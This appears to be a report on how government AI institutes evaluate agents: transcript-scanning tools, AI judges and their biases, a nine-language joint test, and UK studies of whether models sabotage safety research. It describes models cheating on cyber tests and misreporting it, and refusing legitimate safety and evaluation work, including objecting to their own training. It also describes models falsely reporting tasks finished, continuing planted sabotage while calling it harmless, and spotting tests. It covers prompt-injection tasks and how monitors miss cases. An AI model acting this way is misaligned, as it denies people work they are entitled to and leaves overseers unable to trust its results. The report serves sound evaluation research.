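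At 20 minutes per transcript, checking the single reviewer's 226 flags would take 75 hours, and checking the 41 flags from the independent vote would take about 14. Reading every transcript would take 3,333 hours, but CAISI would never have done that, so the difference should not be counted as time saved. The AI reviewers let CAISI search all its logs, when it could otherwise have managed only a sample. CAISI gave no figure for the staff time that went into building and checking the system.

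### Scores that come out too low

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but other faults make it look less capable, which may be worse for a government trying to find out whether the model is dangerous. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarised an early search for such faults in October 2025. The search covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models, made by two unnamed developers. Each model attempted 71 private hacking challenges ten times each.

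AISI's researchers began by reading a selection of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They noticed that some models refused to take part, and used ordinary software to measure how often this happened. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of one model's transcripts clustered at around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology for not complying. The model usually entered them through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals had counted as failures in the pass rate. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

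Manually reading a few transcripts, then plotting their lengths and searching for keywords, had uncovered the most serious fault in the results. AISI used an AI scanner for behaviour that is harder to define by keyword, such as an agent gradually giving up, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. The scanner used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each message separately for a given statement. On tasks that no model had solved, three of the models made statements of this kind in 20–60% of their messages.

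AISI spent about £300 on the scans in total, including about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one kind of statement would cost about £2,100, roughly the cost of employing a technical staff member for two days by IFP's estimate. A person spending 20 minutes on each transcript would need over a year to read them all. However, the £300 doesn't cover the human work needed to find out how often the scanner was wrong. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's answers, and it acknowledged that a statistical validation would have been better.

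### Building a scanner and testing it

CAISI and AISI each built their own tools for this work, and have since pooled much of what they learned in Inspect Scout, which AISI developed with Meridian Labs. A Scout scanner is a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result such as a label or a count. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness and attempts to use missing commands. Some scanners call an AI model, while others search for a pattern. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the centre helped shape Scout's features around its own needs. Teams that don't use Inspect can import transcripts from several other systems, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

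In April 2026, researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations explained how to build such a scanner. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the purpose, organising the logs, reading some of them, sharpening the question, building the scanner, validating it and only then using the results. Most of these steps depend on human judgement. Dubois and colleagues note that people are often tempted to skip the reading.

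Their worked example began with a model that had done surprisingly badly on hacking challenges. Its transcripts contained refusals, but a search for words such as "sorry" missed many of them because models refuse in different ways. The researchers then wrote an AI scanner with four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998.

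F1 combines two quantities: precision, the share of flags that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. It is calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a perfect scanner scores 1. The single reviewer in the cheating example would score only 0.21, and the vote with independent errors 0.82.

A score of 0.998 is impressive, but refusals are among the easiest things to recognise in a transcript. One researcher supplied the labels. The team also revised a category after looking at the scanner's mistakes, so a second run on the same samples was not an independent test. It is also unclear which model produced the score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and attributes the result to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in the next. The choice of model matters because Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole set-up again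 whenever the scanner's model changes. They also recommend using the most recent models, so a team that follows both recommendations has to repeat the validation every few months.

Validation is much harder for cheating. At a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 400 transcripts would contain about one cheat, which is too few to measure how many the scanner misses. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags all internet use, and having people label what it finds. Teams can also use synthetic examples. Both provide more cheats to test with, but neither covers a way of cheating that nobody has thought of.

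The paper therefore recommends that people also read some of the transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. If somebody reads 300 unflagged transcripts at random and finds no cheating, the true rate among the unflagged could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. In a set of 10,000, that would be 100 missed cheats, over three times as many as the example contains. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would mean reading about 3,000 transcripts, or 1,000 hours' work. The multiplier's r is therefore small for a team that checks only flagged transcripts, but very large for one that wants to be confident it has missed almost nothing.

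### One run of 13 million tokens

A single transcript can now be too long for a person to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that AISI developed with help from Meridian Labs and released in October 2026. The paper demonstrates the tool on a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours.

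Transect turns such a run into a timeline. Ordinary code extracts recorded facts, such as when the agent launched a sub-agent or a human operator sent a message. AI judges then label what the agent was doing at each point, using categories the evaluators define in advance for a whole family of tests. Every label links to the passage it describes, so a reviewer can check the label against the source and disagree.

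In the demonstration, Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. The timeline showed a long period of technical set-up at the start and a lot of drafting and self-review at the end. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have hardly looked for new ideas, or the scanner may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label. With the tool, a reviewer can find such a question in minutes or hours rather than weeks, but still has to work out the answer.

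All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs, which is a measure of the judge's consistency. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement can reflect shared errors and does not establish that a label is correct. Five readings by one model are close to the case in the last row of the voting table, and here the judge was also the model that had produced the transcript. Transect can use several different models. It can also send doubtful labels, and a small sample of the others, to a second AI check, but by default the same model does this check and is shown its earlier answer.

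The same study included a stronger check that did not use an AI judge. The researchers looked up the agent's references in public databases and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. An unconfirmed reference may still be real.

Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of judge, of categories and of how to divide up a transcript can all change a finding, and that the judge produces more text for somebody to interpret. Transect records these choices so that others can question them. The demonstration was not a timed comparison, so it does not show how much faster a reviewer works with the tool.

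### Cheating in all five models

CAISI's logs came from models released up to 2025. In July 2026, AISI published results for five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by acting outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. Agents searched the web for solutions, probed the testing software for the answer and attacked systems that weren't their targets.

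The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often five models cheated or tried to, over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In total, that is about 261 of 2,375 runs. These rates are far higher than CAISI's, which count only successful attempts.

CAISI (2025) warned that cheating might become a greater threat if more capable models also got better at finding new ways to cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks that training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, have a strong influence. The two positions are compatible, because a more capable model could try to cheat no more often than a weaker one but succeed more often or hide it better.

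When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it, so evaluators could not rely on self-reports to reduce their reading. The models described what they had done as wrong less than 50% of the time. They often called it permitted, which may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

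AISI therefore relied on an AI monitor that read each run's reasoning and actions. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats that people had found by hand. The test gives a rough indication of how many cheats the monitor misses, but only among the kinds that people can spot, so AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

AISI still manually reviews transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge, none of the successes it reported came from cheating. This review delays reliable results, and AISI worries that faster release schedules will leave too little time for it. At 20 minutes per transcript, reading all 2,375 in the cheating study would take almost 800 hours, while reading only the 261 that the monitor flagged would take 87. A team can safely limit itself to the flagged transcripts only if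 it knows how much cheating the monitor missed in the other 2,114.

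## Joint international tests and the reliability of AI judges

To find out how often an AI judge is wrong, people have to mark some of the same work. That takes time, and a test in Telugu or Kiswahili also requires speakers of those languages, whom most institutes do not employ. In 2025, institutes from nine jurisdictions divided this marking among themselves in a joint exercise on AI agents.

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in the exercise.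 The US, the network's tenth member, is not listed as a participant, although one strand used CAISI's version of Cybench.

### Two strands and nine languages

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the exercise, which AISI first summarised in July 2025. The institutes identify the models only by letter because they wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank them.

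Singapore led the strand on data leaks and fraud. The agents were Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, for a total of 2,808 runs. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

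Singapore ran the main tests and covered Hindi. Other countries covered Farsi and Telugu (Canada), French (France), Japanese (Japan), Kiswahili (Kenya), Korean (South Korea) and Mandarin (Australia). Three institutes checked Singapore's annotations of the English runs. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks, some about mobile payments.

Two other models judged every run. Model C was large and closed, while Model D was smaller and open-weight, and its developer claimed support only for English. Each judge read the task, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and its final answer, then chose a verdict from a list of ways the agent could pass or fail.

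The UK led the cybersecurity strand. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 40 hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Software can check whether an agent found a flag, so this strand provides little evidence about AI judges. It did suggest ways for small teams to save computation. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and uncertainty about the success rate shrank little after five attempts. More capable models may well benefit more from a higher limit.

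### Where judges and people disagreed

Model C disagreed with the human annotators about whether a run passed in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23–41%. Several institutes also broke down the figures for their own languages:

| Language | Model C, fraud | Model C, leaks | Model D, fraud | Model D, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
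| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

Some of these figures exceed the overall ranges, probably because institutes counted differently. The Mandarin figures seem to include runs that people marked "not applicable", which the overall rates leave out. Even so, the judges did far better in English, French and Korean than in Hindi or Kiswahili. In Telugu, both judges disagreed with people in 35–40% of cases. One Telugu task asked the agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code. Both agents complied in English and Telugu, but Model D, acting as judge, failed them in English and passed them in Telugu.

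The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, although people counted this as partial compliance. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

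Several of these mistakes involve events partway through a run. Seah and colleagues also found more disagreement in this exercise than in the network's previous one, which tested chat answers, though the models and tasks differed. Longer transcripts may therefore be harder to judge, but the published results can't confirm this because they break down the rates by language and type of risk, not by length.

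Japan's results contain the most worrying error for a government that wants to compare companies. On innocent requests that risked a leak, people passed one agent in 68% of the English runs and the other in 28%. The AI judge passed them in 68% and 72%, which reversed the ranking. There were only 25 such tasks, but the 44-point gap between the judge and people on the second agent is too large to be explained by a few unusual cases.

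The human marks were imperfect too. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some used "not applicable" much more readily than others. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from vague tasks.

Singapore and South Korea tried to remove that vagueness in a follow-up. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave the judge between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each of 12 tasks. A criterion would be whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. They still found gaps in how the judges interpreted the criteria. But other research supports the approach. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, identifies a marking scheme written for the task as the most effective way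 to increase agreement with human graders. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge with a clear list of protected information agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks.

An AI judge can agree with people in most cases and still err mostly in one direction. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a test of whether office agents misuse confidential details, matched the human consensus in 88% of cases. In 38 of its 43 mistakes, it overlooked information that the agent had used.

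### Agreement corrected for chance

A judge can agree with people often without being any good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose people pass 35 of 100 runs and a judge passes 50. They agree on 30 passes and 45 failures, so the observed agreement is 75%. If the judge had assigned its 50 passes at random, the expected agreement would be 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. The judge in *AgentCIScope* had a kappa of 0.83.

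The main disagreement rates from the joint exercise are not corrected for chance agreement. People passed Model A in about 57% of its English runs and Model B in about 24%. In Telugu those rates fell by roughly 25 and 10 points, to an average of about 23% across the two models. A judge that failed every Telugu run without reading it would therefore have disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases. That is a lower rate than either real judge achieved, but such a judge would be useless, with a kappa of 0.

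Canada's institute ran into a related problem when it tried a small safety classifier on the Telugu prompts. The classifier flagged 96.5% of the prompts about leaks as harmful, and the institute considered it promising. But only 29 of the 79 leak tasks came from malicious users, so most of the flags must have fallen on requests the exercise had classed as benign.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking an AI judge against human marks on a representative sample. A sample in English is not representative of Telugu. The list of questions for researchers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a human check for each language.

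The guidance also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the human sample to correct the judge's average:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this correction with a judge that prefers long answers. The judge stays biased, but the sample marked by people shows by how much. Suppose the judge in the kappa example passes 50% of 1,000 runs, and the 100 runs that people marked are a random sample of those 1,000. The correction is then −15 points, and the corrected pass rate is 35%.

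This gives a way to calculate how much human marking a judge replaces. The corrected rate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 100 human marks alone would give a margin of about 9 points, so this judge saves no human marking, although giving its verdicts less weight would recover a small benefit. If a better judge agreed with people on 92 of the 100, with seven errors too lenient and one too strict, the margin would fall to about 6 points, the same as about 225 human marks would give. Even with an unlimited number of judged runs, the 100 marks would be equivalent to no more than about 300 marks without a judge. A judge with 92% agreement therefore multiplies human marking by two or three for this purpose.

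### Estimating the judge's bias along with the result

A judge's errors may change with the models it marks, so a check done before the real evaluation may not hold during it. AISI's researchers proposed estimating the judge's errors and the evaluation's results together. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* introduces the method, and *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics.

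Suppose a person and an AI judge both mark answers from models A and B on a scale of 1 to 10. The statistical model assumes that each mark reflects a hidden, continuous quantity φ:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into the ten marks. They can be unevenly spaced, since the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The chance of a mark above a cutpoint c is 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − c)).

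This example uses invented values of β₀ = 0.2, β₁ = −0.4 and β₂ = 0.5, with the cutpoint between 5 and 6 set at zero. The table gives φ, with the chance of a mark of 6 or more in brackets. The last row adds a judge that is equally strict but gives model A a bonus of 0.6.

| Grader | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.1 (75%) | 0.1 (52%) |
| Strict judge | 0.3 (57%) | −0.7 (33%) |
| Strict judge that favours A | 0.9 (71%) | −0.7 (33%) |

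The strict judge marks both models 0.8 lower than the person does but puts A ahead by the same 1.0, so a team could use it to compare the two models without correction. The judge that favours A puts it ahead by 1.6, because it marks A only 0.2 below the person's level and B 0.8 below. The team can detect this by adding a separate term for each pairing of grader and model. Japan's figures follow the same pattern, since the judge there matched people's scores on one agent and scored the other far too high.

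AISI's method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term, which matters with small samples. In the paper's example of favouritism, some of the ranges overlap, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that they would need more data to be sure. The method can also separate steady bias from random error. In another example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero but rose substantially once the researchers adjusted for each grader's usual strictness. A team can correct for a judge that is consistently strict or lenient, but it would have to replace one that marks at random.

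All of these examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can work but don't measure how biased real judges are. The method also needs human marks on the models being compared, though it makes good use of a few hundred.

### Judges that favour their own company's models

The concern about favouritism comes from experiments. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models recognise their own writing and give it higher marks. Removing the author's name from an answer may therefore not be enough to prevent favouritism. AISI adds that some studies found judges also favour other models from their own family.

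Most of this research concerns written answers, where style can affect the score. An AI judge probably has less room for bias towards its maker's models when it only has to decide whether an email contained a password. But a government that uses a company's own judge to score that company's model cannot assume there is no such bias. It would need human scores for that model and at least one rival to tell whether the judge favours its maker's model or scores every model too high.

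In the network's previous exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and took the simplest precaution, using a judge from neither model family. In the later exercise on agents, all four models are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether either judge came from the same developer as an agent it marked.

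### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using another company's judge removes one reason for bias, but the new judge may make the same mistakes as the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI judges marked AI-written answers to the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They all gave higher marks than the official examiners and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners had found. Models C and D also both tended to be too lenient.

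In the Kiswahili tests, each judge disagreed with people in about 45% of cases on leak tasks. If the judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 20% of runs, and they would contradict each other on about half. A team that checked only the contradictions would have to read half the runs and would still miss the 20% where both judges were wrong. If the judges always erred together, they would never contradict each other, so the team would read nothing and get about 45% of the results wrong. The published rates cover each judge separately, so the share of runs on which both were wrong could be anything up to about 45%.

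Some errors do differ between judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, found large differences in strictness. Averaging the scores of several judges, as CAISI does with its three reviewers, can even out these differences. The audit also found that providers sometimes change a judge model without notice or withdraw it during a study, so a measurement of its bias may soon be out of date. Remeasuring strictness costs only a few hundred dollars, by the audit's estimate.

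Agreement between two companies' judges is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The sample for human marking should include runs on which the judges agree, especially runs that both passed.

### What pooling gained and cost

Pooling worked well for the human marking. An institute that wanted all nine languages would have had to annotate 2,808 runs alone. Instead, each institute annotated one to three languages, or 312 to 936 runs, and got results for three to nine times as many runs as it annotated. That figure leaves out the time spent on coordination, and it applies only if the institute had a use for all nine languages. Kenya probably needed the Kiswahili results most and had to annotate those itself. It benefited from ready-made tasks, tools and annotation guides, and from Singapore running the tests.

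Native speakers also noticed things that the scores didn't show. In some of the Farsi tests, agents seemed better than in English at resisting hidden instructions, but Canada's annotators looked more closely and concluded that the agents were often just failing to carry them out. The annotators expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language.

To prepare the tests, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and had to agree on which parts of a tool's code to translate. If a name appeared in one writing system in the task and another in the tool, the agent could fail for that reason alone. Machine translation helped with first drafts, but people had to review them, and the institutes could not test every translated tool.

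The report lists 70 contributors and has some inconsistencies, as might be expected with so many. In the cybersecurity results, Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, but the summary attributes this to Model F. Appendices by different institutes also give Model A's pass rate in English as anything from 57% to 60%. Seah and colleagues give no total for staff hours, so readers can't subtract the time spent on coordination from the time saved on marking.

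Smaller projects may offer a better balance. Singapore and South Korea agreed on their 12 tasks and criteria, then built separate test environments to see whether the set-up affected the findings. Separate environments saved less engineering than a shared one would have, but they let the two countries check each other's work. France's institute, INESIA, advises teams with few resources to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with light tests, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

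Agreement among ten members also takes time. The guidance the network completed in July 2026, a year after the first summary of the agent exercise, does not cover tests of agents. Members plan to address agents next, but by then agents will probably be completing much longer tasks.

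## Testing models with other models: the UK's research-sabotage study

In the joint exercise, people wrote the tasks and AI models only marked the results. AISI gave AI models more of the work in two studies of whether a model would sabotage safety research. In the first, an Anthropic model ran the tests by simulating the user and the tools, and three of the four models tested were also Anthropic's.

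### What AISI wanted to know

AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, including for safety work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* lists ways such an assistant could do damage, including weakening safeguards, putting subtle bugs into the software that oversees other models, and poisoning a future model's training data. A model might do this if it had learned to protect its own abilities, or those of its successors, even when that conflicted with its intended purpose.

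AISI was testing what a model will do when it has the opportunity, which AISI considers a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a model that behaves well in a hundred settings may still behave badly in the next one.

The same worry applies to a government institute that lets AI research assistants write its test code or analyse its results. An assistant that quietly weakened a test could make a dangerous model look safe. AISI's staff already use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the study included logs of their work.

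### How a scenario becomes a test

AISI built on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes a short plain-language instruction about the situation to explore. An auditor model makes a plan and holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating the people and tools that model deals with. An AI judge then scores the transcript on several safety-related measures, so people can review the most worrying cases first.

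Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, made their scenarios by combining four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | A sensitive one, such as reducing self-preservation or needless whistle-blowing in models, or an ordinary one, such as improving their mathematics |
| Activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for live traffic |
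| Threat of replacement | The research changes the model under test itself, or a different model |
| Autonomy | The model works alone, or helps a user |

This design saves a lot of writing. In a hypothetical case, 20 short pieces of text covering ten purposes, eight activities and two settings for the threat would combine into 160 scenarios. Every scenario gives the model a chance to do a bad job on purpose. For instance, if the task is to write training data that makes a future model less protective of itself, the model could write data that doesn't work.

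The auditor receives the full description and simulates everything the model interacts with. When the model is helping a user, the auditor writes the user's messages and the results of each tool call. When the model works alone, the auditor supplies only the tool results and, if the model stops too early, a standard notice.

The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, which it often does after the tested model refuses or mentions being tested. One run can therefore have several branches, and the result depends on which ones the team counts. Souly and colleagues measured the rate of test mentions in three ways. If a model mentions a test in the first two of three branches, the rate is 100% if a mention in any branch counts, 0% if only the last branch counts, and 67% if the branches are averaged.

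The standard version of Petri often produced unconvincing settings. Without enough guidance, the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools or implausible users, or returned results that looked fake. AISI therefore built an imitation of Claude Code as Anthropic might run it internally. The researchers intercepted the requests the real product sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations, so the auditor only had to invent the tools' results.

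### Whose models did what

The first study used Anthropic's products in most roles:

| Role | Who or what filled it | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing software | Petri, with AISI's additions | Anthropic and AISI |
| Models under test | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview") | Anthropic |
| Model under test | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
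| First check for sabotage | An AI judge that the paper does not name | Not stated |
| Final decision on sabotage | AISI's researchers | – |

Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the models under test. Souly and colleagues chose it because it seemed the best auditor in their early, informal comparisons. That is a sensible reason if the only aim is a convincing test, but it doesn't address the auditor's independence from the models it tests.

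A clean result for GPT-5 is weaker evidence than the same result for a Claude model, because AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. GPT-5 also writes little when it calls tools, and the test setting, which imitated Anthropic's own product, may have been less natural for it.

The second study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four more models, all from Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Seven of the eight models in the two studies were Anthropic's. The researchers again built on Petri, this time running the models inside Claude Code itself. Kai Fronsdal, first author of the original Petri paper, was one of the study's five authors. AISI's summary doesn't say which models acted as auditor or judge.

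This did not let Anthropic decide the outcome, because AISI wrote the scenarios and its researchers made the final decision on every case of sabotage they reviewed. But an auditor controls how much temptation the other model faces, and it could tempt models from its own family less, much as some AI judges give models from their own family higher marks. No evidence has emerged that Sonnet 4.5 did so. AISI could have checked by repeating a sample of the scenarios with an auditor from another company.

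Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, Inspect's co-developer, so the software now depends less on Anthropic. But a team that wants a capable auditor model still has to pay for access to one, usually from a company whose models it tests.

### No confirmed sabotage, many refusals

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. The AI judge flagged a small share of runs, but the researchers read a subset of these and found only false alarms. In most, the model had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. The researchers' best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

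The team had trouble tuning the judge because they had no real case of sabotage to use. People could correct its false alarms, but nobody could measure how many sabotaging models it would miss. One way to measure misses is to plant such models, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did at Anthropic. They tested the company's own audit on models trained to commit sabotage but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only three sabotaging models tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). A model that concealed its sabotage would also be harder to catch.

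Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently declined to help with research on safety-related behaviour, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 hardly at all. The purpose of the research had the largest effect on whether models refused. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, which is some evidence that the models were not protecting themselves.

The two models gave several reasons. They sometimes defended the behaviour the research was meant to remove, for example by stating that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. They also objected to taking part in their own training, or to changing a live product without approval from people at Anthropic. A safety team would hope to hear some of these objections from an assistant, even though they hindered the task.

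When the models worked alone, they often called the tool for reporting a finished task without having attempted it. Some then complied after two or three automatic notices to continue. A team that left such an assistant unattended could easily mistake the first report for completed work.

The auditor also influenced the refusal rate. Its instructions were to convince the model that the task was against its interests and get it to "sneakily sabotage the task" without refusing. In scenarios meant to be harmless, the auditor sometimes made the task more provocative. For example, it turned a project to improve mathematics into one that taught models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping them learn. When AISI removed this pressure from the instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more.

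### When the assistant refuses the evaluators

AISI's researchers also met refusals in their own work. One of them asked Sonnet 4.5, which was also the study's auditor, to help format text describing the study's scenarios. The model declined because the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful abilities.

In the other case, a researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in ordinary use when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation and agreed only after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the explanation.

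Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal, and later models seem much more willing to help. In the second study, Mythos Preview and the pre-release Opus 4.7 almost never refused safety research tasks. But a small team has little control over such changes. A supplier could just as easily make its next model more cautious, so an institute that plans its staffing around one assistant takes a risk even if it never loses access.

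*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, describes Anthropic's plan, in a narrow set of cases, to alter users' requests and steer the model's answers without telling them, to avoid helping anyone else develop frontier models. Unlike an open refusal, this would not have shown users that something had gone wrong. After strong objections, Anthropic gave up the secrecy within 48 hours and visibly switched users to an older model instead. Evaluators aren't developing frontier models, but an automatic filter might misclassify some of their work, such as training a model to test a safeguard, as frontier development.

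### Runs that begin with sabotage

In the second study, the models worked alone in all 297 scenarios. Kirk and colleagues again found no unprompted sabotage, and human reviewers attributed the AI judge's flags to errors. All four models sometimes completed only part of a task. This is hard to interpret because a model at the limit of its ability and a model holding back might produce similar work.

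The researchers added a test that starts after the sabotage has begun. A separate model writes a realistic work history in which an assistant has started to undermine a research project. The researchers cut the history off at various points and give it to the model under test as if it were the earlier part of its own run. The model can then point out the damage and repair it, or continue the sabotage.

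| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, pre-release | 0% |

The researchers also compared a model's private reasoning with what it told the user in cases where the planted history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it. Mythos Preview presented the work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why they differ.

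Models in ordinary use do not normally start partway through sabotage begun by another model, and AISI accepts that testing them this way gives less direct evidence. But AISI notes that a company may run several models on one project, so that one takes over another's work. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, though AISI regards this link as unproven.

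A model could also notice that it had not written the history, an ability the researchers call prefill awareness. They found little of it in any of the four models, so it probably doesn't explain Opus 4.7's perfect score. However, Opus 4.7 mentioned notably often in the unprompted scenarios that it might be in a test. It may be better behaved than the others, or just more careful when it suspects a test.

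### How models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a clean result misleading, so in the first study Souly and colleagues tried to find out what lets a model recognize a test. The task itself may look suspicious, or the surroundings may look fake.

To separate the two, the researchers took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code and had a model summarise what each person wanted done. They then ran the same tasks through their imitation of Claude Code, with the auditor playing the user and the tools. Since the tasks were the same, a model could tell the real logs from the imitations only by their surroundings. When shown one of each and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. The imitation was also more convincing than Petri's standard version. In comparisons on sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 picked the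 standard version as more test-like 74% of the time.

Although the surroundings had therefore become fairly convincing, all the models in these comparisons could still tell the sabotage scenarios from staff's everyday programming, often because the tasks had such high stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable. They also argue that it may not matter if a real assignment of the same kind would make a model equally suspicious, because the model would then behave the same way in both. This seems right for a model that has no other way to tell the test from the real assignment.

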